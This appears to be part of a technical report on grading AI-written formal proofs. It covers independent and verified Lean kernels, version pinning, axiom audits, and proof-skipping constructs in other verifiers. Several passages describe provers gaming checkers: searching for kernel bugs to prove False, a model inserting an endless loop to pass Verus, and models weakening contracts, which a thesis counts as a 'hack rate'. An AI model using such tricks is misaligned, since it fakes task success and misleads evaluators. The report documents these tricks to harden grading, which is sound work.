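Patches fix only reported kernel bugs. A grader can guard against the rest by requiring several kernels to accept each proof, or by using a kernel that has been proved correct.

### The argument for several kernels

The case for running more than one kernel goes like this:

1. A proof of a false statement gets past a kernel only by exploiting a fault in it.
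2. People who write kernels separately make different mistakes.
3. The grader counts a proof only if every kernel accepts it.
4. So a bad proof has to exploit a fault in every kernel at once.

Step 1 assumes that Lean's logic is consistent. If it weren't, even flawless kernels would all accept the same proof of `False`. Step 2 is the most open to doubt, and an example with invented numbers shows how much depends on it.

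Suppose each kernel wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 invalid proofs. If their faults are unrelated, two kernels will both accept 1 in a million invalid proofs (1/1,000 × 1/1,000), and three will all accept 1 in a billion.

Suppose the author of one kernel copied part of the other, so that it also accepts a fifth of the invalid proofs that fool the original. Both kernels then accept 1 in 5,000 invalid proofs (1/1,000 × 1/5), 200 times as many as before. Adding a third kernel with the same copied code would barely lower that rate.

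The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes this external checker as derived directly from the official C++ kernel and "not really an independent implementation". It inherited the official kernel's handling of inductive types, including the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", so running both kernels gave a grader no extra protection against that bug.

Programmers can also make the same mistake without copying. The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests. In late November 2026, nine of its 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs, for a total of 29 wrong acceptances. Sixteen of the 29 came from five tests of nested inductive types, and six checkers accepted the same invalid proof. Some of these checkers are variants of one another and many are experimental, so mature kernels may share fewer faults. But the results suggest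 that faults are concentrated where the logic is hardest to implement.

### Why averages mislead

A submitter can search for invalid proofs that pass, whereas the calculations above assume that invalid proofs are drawn at random. If one random invalid proof in a million fools both kernels, three million attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one that does, and a prover that could read the kernels' source code would do much better than random. It also needs only one success, since a single proof of `False` works on every problem. A grader therefore needs to know how hard it is to find any proof that all the kernels wrongly accept, which an average error rate doesn't measure.

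Unrelated bugs in two kernels can also combine to let an invalid proof pass both, as bugs in the official kernel and an old version of nanoda did in the Collatz case. A missing check in one kernel is especially dangerous because it can combine with almost any mistake in the other.

De Moura still sees the case as evidence for independent kernels, since the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs. That's fair, although a model with enough attempts may find two such bugs.

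### nanoda, lean4lean and the Arena

Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust. It reads exported proofs, divides the work among several threads and lets the user choose which axioms to permit. According to the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid test proofs, accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones and declined the other two. Since the Collatz case, the online version of Comparator has run nanoda by default.

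Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean, as part of a project to prove a Lean kernel correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) explains that Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel than Rocq's, partly because people kept finding soundness bugs in Rocq. Like nanoda, lean4lean rejected all the invalid tests, but it also rejected seven valid ones. If a grader requires every kernel to accept a proof, a false rejection by any one of them fails an honest submission, so it makes sense to investigate disagreements first.

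The Arena ranks checkers by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid proofs they reject, and then by speed. Its small tutorial tests, which cover Lean's logic one feature at a time, have made new kernels much easier to write. Breitner counted five checkers in February 2026, and by November there were entries written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX.

There are fewer independent checkers than the number of entries suggests. For example, *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental fork of nanoda that skips some type comparisons to save time. An author's confidence in a kernel isn't a good guide to its soundness either. *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls its kernel "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the kernel accepted two of the invalid tests.

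Lean users can run several kernels without installing them separately. By default, `lake check` uses only the official kernel, but with the `--paranoid` option it also runs nanoda, lean4lean and two verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. According to de Moura, this mode also runs a version of the official kernel with a hardened memory allocator, which stops the check if memory becomes corrupted instead of letting it return a wrong answer. This addresses a kind of fault found in August.

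`lake check` suits an author rechecking a project, but a grader still needs `lake comparator` to compare the statements.

### Paulson's spare car

Lawrence Paulson doubts that independent checkers have been useful in practice. He wrote in Machine Logic that he knew of no case where one had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

Paulson also thinks that storing proofs is unnecessary. Isabelle and the HOL systems follow a design by Robin Milner in which theorems are a protected data type, and only the kernel's rules of inference can create them. Once the program has a theorem, it can discard the steps that led to it. Lean keeps the whole proof term, which takes a lot of memory. Paulson regards the stored proof as a cumbersome backup in case the kernel fails. In the Collatz case, the kernel failed and so did the backup. He blames the kernel's failure on the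 practice of storing proofs, because the systems that do this also put so much into the kernel.

Nanoda was immune to every bug that OpenAI's search found in the official kernel, and it caught both exploits of August's cache bug. This doesn't fully answer Paulson, who asked for a case where the second checker discovered the bug, because here an AI found the bugs.

For grading, though, nanoda only needs to reject a false proof. The submission then fails even if nobody knows why the official kernel accepted it. Nanoda's record of rejecting such proofs is good but not perfect, because it also accepted one that exploited the official kernel's faulty test for proofs.

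Stored proofs are also more useful when the grader doesn't know the author. In Milner's design, rechecking a development normally means rerunning its proof scripts in the same program as the kernel. With an exported proof, the grader reads plain data and can use any checker on any machine. Paulson's objection is strongest for communities where people mostly check their own work.

His complaint about the size of Lean's kernel is stronger, and the Lean developers are addressing a similar concern. Arthur Adjedj is working on a "kernel renovation" that simplifies the logic the kernel must implement, and on simpler kernels with specifications that are easier to check.

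### What a verified kernel proves

A verified kernel comes with a proven theorem about everything it could accept, so it doesn't depend on different programmers making different mistakes. For con-leche, the theorem is that every environment it accepts has a model in set theory.

A model translates Lean into sets. In the notation that Breitner used for an earlier prototype, [e] is the set that the expression e stands for. The translation has to respect Lean's rules:

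- If e has type T, then [e] is a member of [T].
- If e and e′ are equal by definition, then [e] and [e′] are the same set.

The model interprets `False` as the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to be a member of the empty set. Since the empty set has no members, an environment containing such a proof has no model, and con-leche therefore never accepts a proof of `False`, however it is built. The same reasoning applies to contradictory axioms, because an environment containing one has no model either.

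The result also addresses the gap in step 1 of the argument for using several kernels. If the logic that con-leche implements were inconsistent, con-leche would accept an environment that has no model, which the theorem rules out.

Breitner first tried a different approach, which he calls a verifying checker. On 30 July, he asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each step in set theory as it ran. If it simplified e to e′, for example, it also had to prove that [e] = [e′]. Such a checker needs no general theorem, because every run produces its own evidence. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow to be practical because it had to carry large set-theoretic expressions and repeat type checks that the ordinary algorithm could skip.

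Proving a theorem about the checker avoids this cost, since one proof covers every later run.

Carneiro has worked on lean4lean for years. The project formalises Lean's type theory and aims to prove that the theory is consistent and that the kernel implements it. At the beginning of August, the consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to finish that part. By December, Breitner had heard rumours that an AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published it.

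### con-leche and con-ron

The con-leche kernel is the first for Lean that is both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude wrote the kernel and its consistency proof under what de Moura calls heavy supervision by Breitner at the Lean FRO.

The proof covers con-leche's source code, but users run a compiled version, and a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make that version accept a false proof. Trail of Bits found a string-slicing bug of this general kind. It appeared only when a program sliced a string at an extremely large position, so it was unlikely to affect ordinary checking, but con-leche's proof would not have exposed it.

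Breitner made con-ron to reduce this risk. He used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the translation refines the original checking algorithm. Con-ron should therefore accept nothing that con-leche's algorithm would reject.

| | con-leche | con-ron |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Lean | Rust |
| What the proof establishes | Every accepted environment has a model in set theory | The program follows con-leche's checking algorithm |
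| Time to check Mathlib in the Arena | 17.0 minutes | 9.55 minutes |
| What the user still has to trust | The set theory; Lean's compiler and runtime, including its large-number library | The set theory; Aeneas's account of Rust; Rust's compiler and runtime |

The two programs share an algorithm but rely on different compilers and runtimes, which reverses the usual idea of an independent kernel. If the theorem about the algorithm is right, a false proof can pass both only by triggering a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's. De Moura considers it very unlikely that the same bug exists in both. Running con-ron adds no protection against a mistake in the theorem's statement, which would affect both programs equally.

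Verification hasn't made these kernels slow. The Arena converts instruction counts to times at a fixed rate of six billion instructions per second, so results from different machines are comparable. By that measure, the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes to check Mathlib and nanoda takes 16.0. In October, de Moura reported that con-leche needed 69% as many instructions as the official kernel and could check Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November, it needed about half as many instructions as the official kernel, according to the Arena's figures.

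Verified kernels take more upkeep. Whenever Adjedj changes the logic, Breitner has to ensure con-leche gets the same change and then repair its proof. The extra work is useful because a change that introduced a contradiction would make the proof impossible to repair.

### What the proof assumes

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system as strong as Lean can prove its own consistency. Any Lean proof that Lean's logic is consistent must therefore assume something extra; con-leche assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent.

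This assumption goes somewhat beyond ordinary mathematics. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) credits Werner and Carneiro with showing that Lean's type theory is consistent if and only if ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent with the existence of infinitely many strongly inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Set theorists have studied them for about a century without finding a contradiction.

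Bresolin and Mamino prove a closer connection for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean can prove such a statement exactly when this extended set theory can. Someone who accepts the set theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic for these statements, only about the programs that implement it.

### Checking the checker

Con-leche is meant to guard against bugs in the official kernel, but its own proof was checked by that kernel, which looks circular. If the official kernel had wrongly accepted the proof, con-leche's guarantee would be unfounded.

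The circularity is less serious than it looks, because the official kernel only has to be right about one fixed proof to support con-leche, and people can inspect that proof and recheck it with other programs. When the kernel scores submissions, it has to be right about every file that anyone might send, including files designed to exploit it. The Arena uses an export of con-leche, apparently including its proof, as one of its tests. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accepted it, including nanoda, seven gave no verdict, and two rejected it. Those two also reject many other valid proofs. Con-leche also accepts its own export, but this is weak evidence, since a faulty checker might accept a faulty proof about itself.

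Checking con-leche's theorem with other kernels can't establish that it states the intended property. Someone has to read the statement and confirm that "accepts" refers to the program people actually run and that "model" has its proper meaning. This is the same problem as matching a submission to the intended theorem, but people only have to solve it once for con-leche, and every later check can rely on the result.

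### The Riemann hypothesis check

Con-leche had its first major test on 20 November 2026, when Sutherland ran the then-current development version on the full export of Alpöge's AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Con-leche accepted all 1,468,418 declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads. Nanoda accepted the same export in 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads.

That gap is surprising, because the two use about the same number of instructions on Mathlib. Con-leche may have shared the work more evenly among its threads, or this proof may contain steps that suit it.

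Lean4lean checked the compiled files one module at a time and accepted them all. Five modules initially hit its default step limit during `decide +kernel` computations, but passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche also has its own version of Comparator's statement matching, which independently confirmed that the proof's five main theorems matched the challenge.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the proof's 17 million lines and obtained the same export. The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers had accepted that export. The statement correctly qualifies the verified kernels' guarantee as "relative to set theory".

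On the first day, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that shipped with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict on the proof because it used a reflexive inductive type, which they didn't support. Members of such a type can contain functions that return further members. The development version of con-leche did support the type.

A grader has to decide in advance how to treat a decline, which is neither a pass nor a rejection. Counting declines as rejections would have failed a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Ignoring them is worse, because a submitter could add an unsupported type to a file to make the verified kernels decline, so that only the weaker kernels' results count. The safest policy is to hold the submission until a newer version of the kernel can check it.

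### Rechecking very large developments

For most submissions, a second kernel adds little checking time. The fastest checker in the Arena, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in the equivalent of 63 seconds on one processor, about 1/32 of the official kernel's time, and answers every test correctly. The Arena reports no correctness proof for nano-lean, but it could run alongside a verified kernel with little added time.

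Projects far larger than Mathlib are harder to compile. Anthropic's 13-million-line Fermat proof is about five times as long as Mathlib, and compiling it required the borrowed machine that Xena describes. Once a proof of this size has been built and exported, rechecking it is comparatively easy. For the 17-million-line Riemann proof, con-leche needed about 50 GB of memory, and the export took 62 GB of disk. At the same ratio of export size to lines of code, the Fermat export would be around 47 GB.

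De Moura mentions proposals for mathematical libraries of more than a billion lines. If checking time, memory use and export size grew in proportion to the number of lines, con-leche could check such a library in about three hours on 64 threads, but it would need around 3 terabytes of memory and the export would be about 3.6 terabytes. For a checker that can use many threads, memory and storage would become a problem well before processor time did. The single-threaded official kernel would also take far too long.

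The Lean developers are working on incremental checking, which would avoid repeating checks from earlier runs. A verified kernel that worked this way would have to trust saved results, so its correctness proof would have to cover how it stores and reuses them. Otherwise, a submitter who could alter the saved results could get an invalid proof accepted.

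## Pinned versions of the prover and its library

Every check described so far runs on a particular version of Lean and Mathlib, and the same proof can pass on one version and fail on another. Graders therefore pin, or fix, the exact versions they use.

### What to pin

A Lean project names its Lean release in the file `lean-toolchain`. Lean's build tool, Lake, records the exact commit (saved state of the source code) of Mathlib and every other dependency in a second file, the manifest. Since Lean 4.26.0, a project can also specify a range of versions for a dependency (Lean, 2025). The command `lake update` then picks the newest version in the range, so a range doesn't pin the dependency to one version.

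The checker and its options also affect whether a file passes. According to the release notes in Axiom Math's *Axiom Lean Engine*, AXLE turned on the `autoImplicit` option by default in April 2026, to match ordinary Lean. With this option, Lean can treat an undeclared symbol as an extra parameter instead of reporting an error. A file that relied on this behavior could fail before the change and pass after it, with the same versions of Lean and Mathlib.

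The problem files also need to be pinned, because people copy and edit benchmarks. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used versions of miniF2F and note that researchers often don't specify in their papers which one they used. Each full copy they audited has 485 or 488 problems and between 0 and 13 certified faults.

### Why a working proof stops compiling

Between January and November 2026, Lean (2026) put out ten regular releases and six patch releases. One release renamed a field from `refl` to `rfl`, which broke code that used the old name. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), a paper on maintaining the library, describes a deprecation system that handles many renamings gracefully, but not the renaming of a whole file, because Lean looks up imports before the system runs.

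Changes to tactics are harder to anticipate. Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes Lean proofs, tested its 26 files on six Lean releases. None of the files import anything, so changes to Mathlib couldn't affect them. But one stopped compiling at Lean 4.33.0 because the tactic `split` no longer took apart certain if-expressions. Another stopped at 4.35.0, which rebuilt `Decidable`, the type behind `decide`. Both theorems were still true, and small repairs fixed the proofs. Only one of the site's 25 sets of checking instructions had named a Lean release.

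Large projects break much more often. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive of formalised mathematics that AI agents maintain, and counts the projects that failed to compile at each upgrade of Lean and Mathlib ("rc" marks a release candidate):

| Upgrade | Projects that failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 44 of 59 | 75% |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 58 of 91 | 64% |
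| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 100 of 143 | 70% |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 19 of 145 | 13% |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 3 of 148 | 2% |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 97 of 191 | 51% |

Version numbers poorly predict how much an upgrade will break. Moving from a release candidate to the finished 4.34.0 broke half the archive, while the step before it broke almost nothing. Lean 4.31.0 put stricter limits on how far it unfolds definitions when deciding whether two expressions are equal, which likely contributed to the breakage in the first row.

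These rates overstate the risk to a single competition proof, because the projects average about 15,000 lines and one bad line can make a whole project fail. In the speed test by Xin and colleagues, 94% of 5,000 short competition proofs compiled. Those proofs came from a collection that had been migrated to Lean 4.27.0, and the migration may already have repaired some of them, so the result doesn't show how many would have compiled without changes.

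### Why the scores aren't comparable

An old problem gets easier if its answer enters the library. *Hint-Based SMT Proof Reconstruction* (2026) measured this effect by accident. Its experiments tested `grind`, a built-in Lean tactic that combines several automated methods, on 4,576 theorems about lists from Lean's own libraries. `grind` proved 1,458 of them with the finished library loaded, but only 439 in the environment where each theorem was originally proved. Both runs used Lean 4.22.0. Some of the extra successes came from `grind` finding the theorem it was supposed to prove.

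An ordinary upgrade would rarely add so many of a benchmark's answers at once, but some benchmarks deliberately contribute results to the library. Liu and colleagues present their 1,506 proofs of missing lemmas as candidates for Mathlib. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a growing collection of open and solved problems, continuously moves supporting results there. Such additions are good for mathematics, but they can make the same benchmark easier for later provers.

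Tactics also improve between releases. Lean's `grind` gained support for reasoning about associative and commutative operations in one release, and the next, 4.25.0, completed its support for injective functions (Lean, 2025). But a newer version doesn't always make proofs easier. *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) points out that a change to the tactic's search that helps one proof can break another.

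Sometimes an update changes the problem itself. ProofNet, a benchmark of university mathematics, has an exercise about perfect sets. Mathlib had no definition of them when the benchmark came out, so ProofNet's developers wrote their own. A later version of ProofNet uses Mathlib's `Perfect`, which comes with many lemmas. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a mathematician would treat the two versions as interchangeable, but a prover would first have to prove them equivalent.

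The number of problems tested can change as well. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) tested only 227 of miniF2F's 244 test problems because of version incompatibilities. If a prover solved 200 of those 227, its score would be 88%. On the full set, its score could be from 82% to 89%, depending on how many of the missing 17 it solved.

Running every prover on one version removes most of these differences, but it still favours models trained on that version. A model trained on an older Mathlib will keep using old lemma names. Small gaps between scores from different versions are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

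### Reproducibility against repair

Pinning the prover and its library keeps a benchmark's verdicts consistent over time, including the wrong ones. For example, DeepSeek's use of Lean 4.9.0 preserved the conditions for the `apply?` fault. *h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, lists PutnamBench as still using Lean 4.27.0 in July and August 2026. That release contains the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof".

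Upgrading would fix the bug, but the fixes come with changes that break proofs. Lean 4.33.0 contains the kernel fixes from the July search, but it also changes a default in how Lean compares types, which Lean (2026) calls "the change most likely to need attention when porting". The developers issued patch releases for the first two July bugs, but only for 4.32. To get those patches, a benchmark on 4.27.0 would also have to adopt the other changes from five regular releases.

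Upgrades also affect provers unequally. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes collections of AI proofs written for Lean 4.20 to 4.28, some of which fail on a newer Mathlib. Longer proofs are more likely to break. Suppose one prover has 100 short proofs, of which 95 still pass after an upgrade, and another has 105 long ones, of which 84 still pass. The second prover drops from first place to second, although nobody has found a mistake in any of its proofs.

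### SafeVerify's backports

A checker can also go back to the old version. SafeVerify works on compiled `.olean` files, which are tied to the Lean release that wrote them, so checking an old proof requires a copy of the tool for that release. *SafeVerify* lists four such backports:

| Lean version | Proofs it can check |
|---|---|
| 4.9.0 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2's miniF2F solutions |
| 4.14.0 | Seed-Prover's published solutions, including its 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad proofs |
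| 4.15.0 | Kimina-Prover's miniF2F solutions |
| 4.20.0 | Trinity's formalisation of a bound related to the abc conjecture |

With a backport, nobody has to rewrite the proofs, so an upgrade can't be the cause of a rejection. The volunteers who rechecked DeepSeek's miniF2F proofs relied on this. But a backport also runs the old kernel. All four releases have the Collatz bug, so a pass doesn't show whether a proof exploits it. This is a small worry for the DeepSeek proofs, since the exploit needs a contrived metaprogram, which should be easy to spot in the source.

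### Three policies

The simplest policy is to freeze everything. This suits a training run, where the same proof should earn the same reward throughout, and an experiment that other people will want to repeat. It works badly for a leaderboard that stays open for years, because anyone can read about the faults in the frozen version and submit a proof that exploits them.

A second option is to upgrade on a schedule and rerun the old entries. Lean offers a project template that automates part of this by upgrading Lean and Mathlib and tagging each upgraded version so that people can return to it. The old proofs still need repairs, which agents make in Lean Pool, but on a leaderboard a repaired proof is no longer quite the original prover's work. It seems fairest to keep the original result with its version and to mark an entry that no longer compiles as "not rerun" instead of failed.

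The problem statements also need porting, and it's hard to confirm that they still mean the same thing afterward. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) ported statements from older projects to Lean 4.34.1, allowing only compatibility changes and dropping any candidate that needed real mathematical rework. It then replaced the proofs with `sorry` and checked that this hadn't changed the statements. However, the check compared them with the ported versions, not the originals, so a porting error could have gone undetected.

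Some graders reward proofs that are likely to survive upgrades. *Verified Proof Refactoring with Codex and Qwen* (2026) scores attempts to improve existing proofs by averaging three percentages: how much shorter the proof is, how much less work Lean does to process it, and the share of required Lean versions on which it passes. It measures Lean's work on a single fixed version, and a proof that fails on that version scores zero. Testing across versions works for self-contained proofs, but research projects are harder to include because, as *Lean Refactor* (2026) notes, their dependencies tie them to one version.

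The third policy is to build with the pinned version and check the exported proof with a current kernel:

1. Build the challenge and the submission in a sandbox, using the pinned Lean and Mathlib.
2. Export both, using an exporter that works with that version.
3. Compare the statements and check the proofs using current releases of Comparator and the kernels.

The export contains the full proof terms along with the library definitions and theorems they use, so the current kernel never has to run an old tactic or find an old lemma in the new Mathlib. If someone finds another kernel bug, the grader can recheck the stored exports without rebuilding anything. De Moura concluded from the Collatz case that people who use an independent kernel need to keep both that kernel and the official one up to date.

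This policy works best for ordinary proofs that use only the standard axioms. It has several limits:

- The export format can change. The grader then needs a converter, or an exporter that writes the new format but still runs on the old Lean.
- A kernel gives special treatment to some basic declarations, such as natural-number arithmetic. If a newer Lean defines them differently, the current kernel may reject or misread an old export.
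- Stricter kernels can reject harmless old declarations, for example ones whose names contain `_nested`.
- Proofs that used `native_decide` in Lean 4.28 or earlier rely on machinery that current kernels no longer have.
- The old elaborator still translates the statement, so its bugs remain, as do any faults in the problem files.

For an old project, a grader would run `lake comparator` on the exports, because `lake check` needs a project on Lean 4.35.0 or later.

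For a public leaderboard, the third policy is usually best. Provers get a stable target, and the kernel, which decides whether a proof is valid, can still receive fixes. When a current kernel rejects an old entry, someone should find out why before removing its point.

### When the axiom list changes

An upgrade can change an audit's output even if the proof still compiles. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line example. Lean has two kinds of equality: `==` is a test that a program can run, and `=` is a statement to prove. The theorem states that if the test finds that a number leaves remainder 0 when divided by 2, then it really does. For the same text, `#print axioms` gives:

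```
Lean 4.35.0:  propext, Quot.sound
Lean 4.36.0:  propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound
```

The proof cites a library lemma that requires a proof that the test agrees with true equality. The author didn't supply one, so Lean searched for it. Up to Lean 4.35.0, the search found a proof that avoids the axiom of choice. According to Artificial Wasteland, 4.36.0 no longer has the entry that the search used, so it finds a longer route that uses choice. The longer route also made some searches exceed their size limit, so on 19 November the Lean developers proposed giving a shorter route priority.

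Eight theorems on the site changed in this way. Adding one declaration to each affected file, with an axiom-free proof of the missing fact, restored the original lists on all six releases.

A grader that permits the three standard axioms would accept the theorem on both versions, but one that forbids choice would accept it in October and reject it in November. An axiom list can also grow because the audit improves, as when Lean repaired the axiom collector in 4.23.0. Every axiom list should therefore come with the Lean version that produced it.

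`lake check` reports the axioms used anywhere in the exported code, including Lean's own basic library, so it isn't a substitute for auditing the theorem. Artificial Wasteland ran it on a project whose single theorem uses no axioms, and the command still listed all three of Lean's standard axioms.

### What to record

*h1* is a good example of how to report versions. For each benchmark, it gives the commit and date of the problem files along with the Lean and Mathlib versions, and it checks the Lean versions against data from the runs. A follow-up on two PutnamBench problems used problem files from a month later but the same Lean and Mathlib versions, so the version numbers alone would not have shown the difference.

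To reproduce a verdict, someone else needs:

| Record | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| Submission | The exact source files, a hash of them, and the export if there is one |
| Problem | The repository, the commit, and any local corrections |
| Build environment | The Lean release, the Mathlib commit, the commits of all other dependencies, and the build options |
| Checker | The versions of the checker, the exporter and every kernel, with their settings |
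| Rules | The theorem names, the permitted axioms, and any definitions the submitter could change |
| Limits | Time, memory, number of threads, and hardware |
| Result | The date, each kernel's answer, the axiom list for each theorem, and any timeout or decline |

Existing tools save only part of this information. SafeVerify can write a JSON file with each declaration's axioms and the reason for any failure, but its documentation shows the Lean version only in the tool's screen output, so a grader that keeps only the JSON would lose the version. Archiving the complete build environment, for example as a container image, is also worthwhile, because a commit is no use if the files it refers to can no longer be downloaded.

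## The same checks in other proof assistants and program verifiers

A grader for another proof assistant would keep much the same records, because every system has some way to skip a proof, add an assumption or change what a statement means. The systems differ more in what they keep after checking. Lean and Rocq keep a proof term that another program can check again, while Isabelle and HOL Light normally keep only the theorem. Dafny and Verus, the program verifiers that graders mostly use for AI-written code, rely on an automated solver's answer and usually leave no proof.

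### Rocq: every gap has its own name

Rocq's logic is close to Lean's, and its kernel also checks proof terms. An author who wants to leave a proof unfinished ends it with `Admitted` instead of `Qed`:

```
Theorem wrong : 2 + 2 = 5.
Admitted.
```

Rocq then adds the statement as an axiom called `wrong`. In Lean, every placeholder leads back to `sorryAx`, so a grader can at least search for one name. Rocq has no common name for placeholders, so a list of permitted axioms is even more important.

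Rocq's `Print Assumptions` command does the job of Lean's `#print axioms`. *Vernacular commands*, a chapter of the manual from when Rocq was called Coq, describes the output as the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem or definition depends on. Requiring an empty list is more realistic than in Lean, because Rocq's basic logic has no axioms. Authors who need excluded middle or choice load them from a library, so the grader has to decide which to permit.

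`Print Assumptions` also reports some safety checks that the author has switched off, such as the check that recursive functions terminate. It doesn't report compiled evaluation, because Rocq builds this into the kernel's equality test. Using `vm_compute` or `native_compute` therefore adds nothing to the command's output, so a grader can't ban these tactics through an axiom audit as it can ban `native_decide`.

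Rocq's replay tool is `rocqchk`, which the Rocq Prover manual describes as a checker for compiled libraries. Like `leanchecker`, it rechecks them in a fresh process but shares most of its kernel code with the main program, so it might not catch a proof that exploits a kernel bug, such as those Claude found in March 2026. It also doesn't compare the theorem with the grader's statement, but Carneiro's suggestion of defining the statement once, in a trusted file, would work here too.

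### Isabelle and HOL Light: no proof to replay

Isabelle also has a `sorry` command. It works while someone is editing, but a batch build rejects it unless the project turns on the `quick_and_dirty` option. The project's configuration file can set this option, so the grader has to supply that file.

Isabelle implements `sorry` as an oracle, a function that creates a theorem without deriving it from the rules of logic. Other oracles accept results from external tools or compiled code. The `eval` method, Isabelle's counterpart to `native_decide`, runs generated code and turns the answer into a theorem. Isabelle tags each theorem that an oracle creates, and anything derived from that theorem inherits the tag. The `thm_oracles` command prints a theorem's tags. It doesn't list axioms that the author added with `axiomatization`, so a grader has to look for those separately.

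Isabelle doesn't need proof terms because it follows Milner's design, in which theorems have an abstract type whose values only the kernel's functions can create. One such function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other parts of the program can call this function but can't create the theorem "B" directly.

Isabelle can record full proof terms, but doesn't by default, so a grader has to rerun the submitter's scripts. These can contain programs in the language ML, which run in the same process as the kernel. The rerun therefore needs a sandbox, and the verdict depends on ML protecting the theorem type.

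HOL Light has the same design, and its proofs are programs in OCaml, a relative of ML. OCaml includes an unsafe conversion that can treat a value as any type, so a malicious script could use it to forge a theorem. An honest author can skip a proof with `CHEAT_TAC`, which adds the goal as an axiom. The function `axioms()` lists every axiom in the session but doesn't show which theorems use them. HOL Light normally has only three axioms, for infinity, choice and extensionality, so a grader can reject any session that contains others.

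Machine Logic recommends HOL Light to people who care most about soundness, and calls Candle, its verified version, "the ultimate". Candle's correctness proof covers the machine code that runs, whereas con-leche's covers only the source code. Candle also runs in a language without OCaml's unsafe conversion. A grader could rerun HOL Light scripts in Candle, though some would need changes.

### Dafny and Verus: trusting a solver

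Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs in Rust. In both, the author gives each function a contract. A `requires` clause states what must be true before a call, and an `ensures` clause states what the function guarantees afterwards:

```
method Double(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == 2 * x
{
  r := x + x;
}
```

Verification works roughly like this:

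1. Dafny translates the code and its contract into logical formulas.
2. It asks a solver called Z3 whether any x could make the result differ from 2x.
3. If Z3 answers that no such x exists, Dafny reports the method as verified.

For harder programs, the author adds hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. The solver does the rest, so these systems need much less proof writing than Lean.

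A grader must also trust the solver and the translation into formulas. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, contrast Lean's small kernel with Z3, a huge program with a history of bugs. They argue that solver-based systems "structurally cannot" offer the same level of trust. This claim is too strong, because Isabelle's `smt` method gets a proof from Z3 and replays it through Isabelle's kernel. But Dafny and Verus don't normally do this, so a grader can only run the verifier again. A failed rerun is hard to interpret, since the solver may just have run out of time.

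Pinned versions matter for program verifiers too. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a training set of 7.7 million verified Verus programs. A Verus release in autumn 2025 changed the language, and some of the programs no longer verified. A language model tried to repair them, but the final set contained only 6.9 million programs.

### Constructs that skip the proof

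Both verifiers let authors declare things without proving them:

| Construct | System | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `assume` | Both | Treats a fact as true from that point on |
| `admit` | Verus | Accepts the current goal |
| `{:axiom}`, `axiom` | Dafny, Verus | Accepts a lemma without a proof |
| `{:verify false}` | Dafny | Turns off verification for a declaration |
| `{:extern}`, `external_body` | Dafny, Verus | Trusts a function's contract without checking its body |
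| `expect` | Dafny | Tests a fact when the program runs, and assumes it during verification |

A grader can't always ban these, because real programs need them to describe hardware and outside libraries. *TLA-Verus* (2026), which turns designs for distributed systems into Verus proof tasks, rejects only the ones a submission adds to the original task. Its checks also catch submissions that import `admit` under another name or hide `assume` inside a macro. A simple text search could miss the renamed `admit`.

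Programs used to be able to avoid the proof in Verus by looping forever, too. A contract describes what is true when a function returns, so a function that never returns satisfies any contract. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* shows a model placing an endless loop just before the result, which let Verus accept the function. Verus now requires a `decreases` clause on loops, which names a quantity that shrinks on each iteration and so proves that the loop ends.

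### When the submitter changes the contract

A model that returns a whole file can make verification easier by changing the contract. The most direct way is to weaken or delete the `ensures` clause. The model can also add a `requires` clause. For example, a sorting function that accepts only empty arrays is easy to verify.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models with Dafny's verification result as the reward, counts a file as a strict success only if it passes the verifier, preserves the protected parts of the task and avoids forbidden constructs. The hack rate is the share of verified files that fail one or both of the last two conditions. If 80 files verify and 60 are strict successes, the hack rate is 25%.

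The benchmarks and training projects protect the contract in different ways:

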